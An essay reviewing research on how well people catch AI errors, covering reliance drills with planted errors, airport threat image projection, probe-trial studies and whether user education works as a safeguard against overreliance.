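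People may share fewer errors with AI models than the models share with each other. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how well people and four AI models detected synthetic images presented as legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong about the same images (correlations of 0.66 to 0.84), but people's results correlated only weakly with any model's (0.26 to 0.34). However, some images may have been judged by only one person, and individuals' random mistakes would weaken the correlation. If the difference is real, combining human and AI judgments could help. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) points out that even a mediocre checker can prevent many failures if its errors differ from the other checker's.

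People may add most to oversight by catching omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that none found were all cases of missing information. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar weakness in AI checks of clinical notes. Given a sound note and a flawed version of it, the AI checkers scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing (0.50 is chance). They cite a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

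A lesson might not help, since Skitka's lesson on automation bias failed to reduce omission errors. A checklist might work better. Fox and colleagues improved the software by making it list the facts in the consultation and look for each one in the note, though it still flagged at most 37% of the notes with omissions. People could learn the same routine, but it would take time, and nobody seems to have tested whether they would keep it up.

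### Reliance drills

An organisation can measure how many errors its staff catch by planting some. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose doing this during ordinary work. In their example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients, and the AI inserts a small medical error in about one email per thousand. If a doctor tries to send that email, the system blocks it and warns the doctor. A doctor who keeps missing the errors might have to take a course. Doctors could suspend the drills in an emergency. Where any false advice would be too dangerous, as in nuclear command, drills would run only in a separate training environment.

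In a small simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct the errors adequately, epocrates reports. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe. A hospital that relied on doctors to review such drafts would catch perhaps a third of the errors.

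In the email example, one planted error per thousand emails is too few to evaluate a course quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accepted errors from 56% to 49%, an organisation would need about 800 planted errors in each of two groups. That means about 800,000 emails per group, or more if each doctor receives several planted errors, because one person's responses tend to be alike. Planting errors more often would speed up the evaluation but interrupt more work.

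### False threats in airport scans

Airports have used a similar method on a large scale. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, bomb or knife to the X-ray image of a real bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. The screener presses a button if they see a threat and learns immediately whether it was planted. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get hardly any feedback, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out.

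Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. Telling good screeners from poor ones with a reliability of 0.7 (1 is perfect) took about 100 images per screener. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for the individual, which took 214 images on average. By that standard, warning a doctor about one missed error may be fair, but sending them on a course because of two or three is hard to justify, although drills can measure a whole department's performance much sooner.

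To check whether the planted images measured the right thing, the airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who did better on the planted images were more likely to find the real items. An organisation could similarly compare drill results with an audit of the AI's natural errors. It would also need to replace the planted errors regularly. The airport's screeners found more planted threats over the years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from skill and how much from familiarity with old images.

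Planting errors can help people catch real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters on a screen. Adding extra targets, followed by feedback, raised the share of ordinary targets they found from 68% to 76% in one experiment, with no significant rise in false alarms. They conclude that people became better at finding targets, not just readier to report them. The false alarm rates are weak evidence for this, because greater readiness alone could have produced the same gain while raising false alarms only slightly, for example from 1% to about 1.8%. Eye-tracking is better evidence, since people looked first at shapes resembling the planted target.

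Planting one kind of target didn't improve detection of a second kind that was never planted. An organisation that planted only invented citations might get staff who check only citations, much as Bahner and colleagues' students learned to catch only the kind of failure they had practised on. The benefit of planting targets also came while the extra targets kept appearing, so organisations may have to keep running drills instead of teaching a course.

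### Control groups and goodwill

Some planted AI errors will be much easier to spot than others, as with simulated phishing emails, so a test that uses them needs an untrained control group. An organisation could randomly choose half its staff to take the course now and half to take it a year later, then plant the same errors in both groups' work. If someone accepted an error, the organisation would have to remove it before it did harm, but without telling either group until the trial ended, because feedback would train the control group too.

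The organisation should count everyone assigned to the course in the trial's results, including those who skip it, and test them again after several months. For each planted error, it should also record what the person did with a comparable right answer. Separate scores for errors caught and right answers rejected would show whether people had become more discerning or only more suspicious. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students that would partly do this, by comparing overall performance as well as overreliance. But the students would finish within an hour, so the trial couldn't show whether the effect lasts.

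Records of naturally occurring errors would also be useful. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether people found each defect during review, after review or after release. Such records would show where reviewers miss real errors, but they would overstate the share of defects that reviewers catch because they leave out defects nobody ever found.

Drills also reduce goodwill. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which phishing simulations increased stress and tired employees with too many warnings, although staff who volunteered for interviews tended to view the exercises favourably. Hunter and colleagues worry that employees will feel anxious if their own tools may trick them at any moment, and that some will switch to AI systems their employer doesn't monitor. The remaining staff would then look careful in the drills while the riskiest use went unseen. Telling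 staff that drills will take place, as the airport did, and reporting results by department would probably reduce the resentment.

### Main safeguard, supplement or box-ticking?

The case for education as a main safeguard is strongest where nobody else can check the answer, such as when someone asks a general chatbot for advice at home. People can also carry what they learn from one product to another. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, skilled users reacted visibly to far more of the AI's failures than novices did, but this correlation doesn't show that a course would produce such users. To justify relying mainly on education, a randomised trial would have to show that ordinary users accept far fewer wrong answers months after a course and don't reject many more right ones. Ibrahim and colleagues expect education to bring diminishing returns if the system's design encourages overreliance.

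Treating education as a supplement to design requires less of a course, which would only have to catch some of the errors that remain after the other safeguards. This position seems the most plausible of the three, because people and software appear to miss different things. But a course that works well by itself may add almost nothing to a system with good automatic checks, as in the example with obvious and subtle errors. An organisation could test whether a course helps by giving it to half the users of a system that already has source links and automatic checks.

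Ho and colleagues note that organisations run security training partly to satisfy regulations or insurance guidelines, and a company can meet such requirements whether or not the training works. Critics who call education a box-ticking exercise can cite this as evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show that the training shifts blame. To show that, they would need evidence that companies with courses cut back on other safeguards, or punished employees for errors that the courses had never been shown to prevent.

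The same course could be a useful supplement in one company and a formality in another, and the difference would show when many employees failed a drill. Hunter and colleagues suggest that widespread failure may call for redesigning how decisions are made, or even for removing the AI. A company that responds to every bad result by retraining employees is treating them as the problem.
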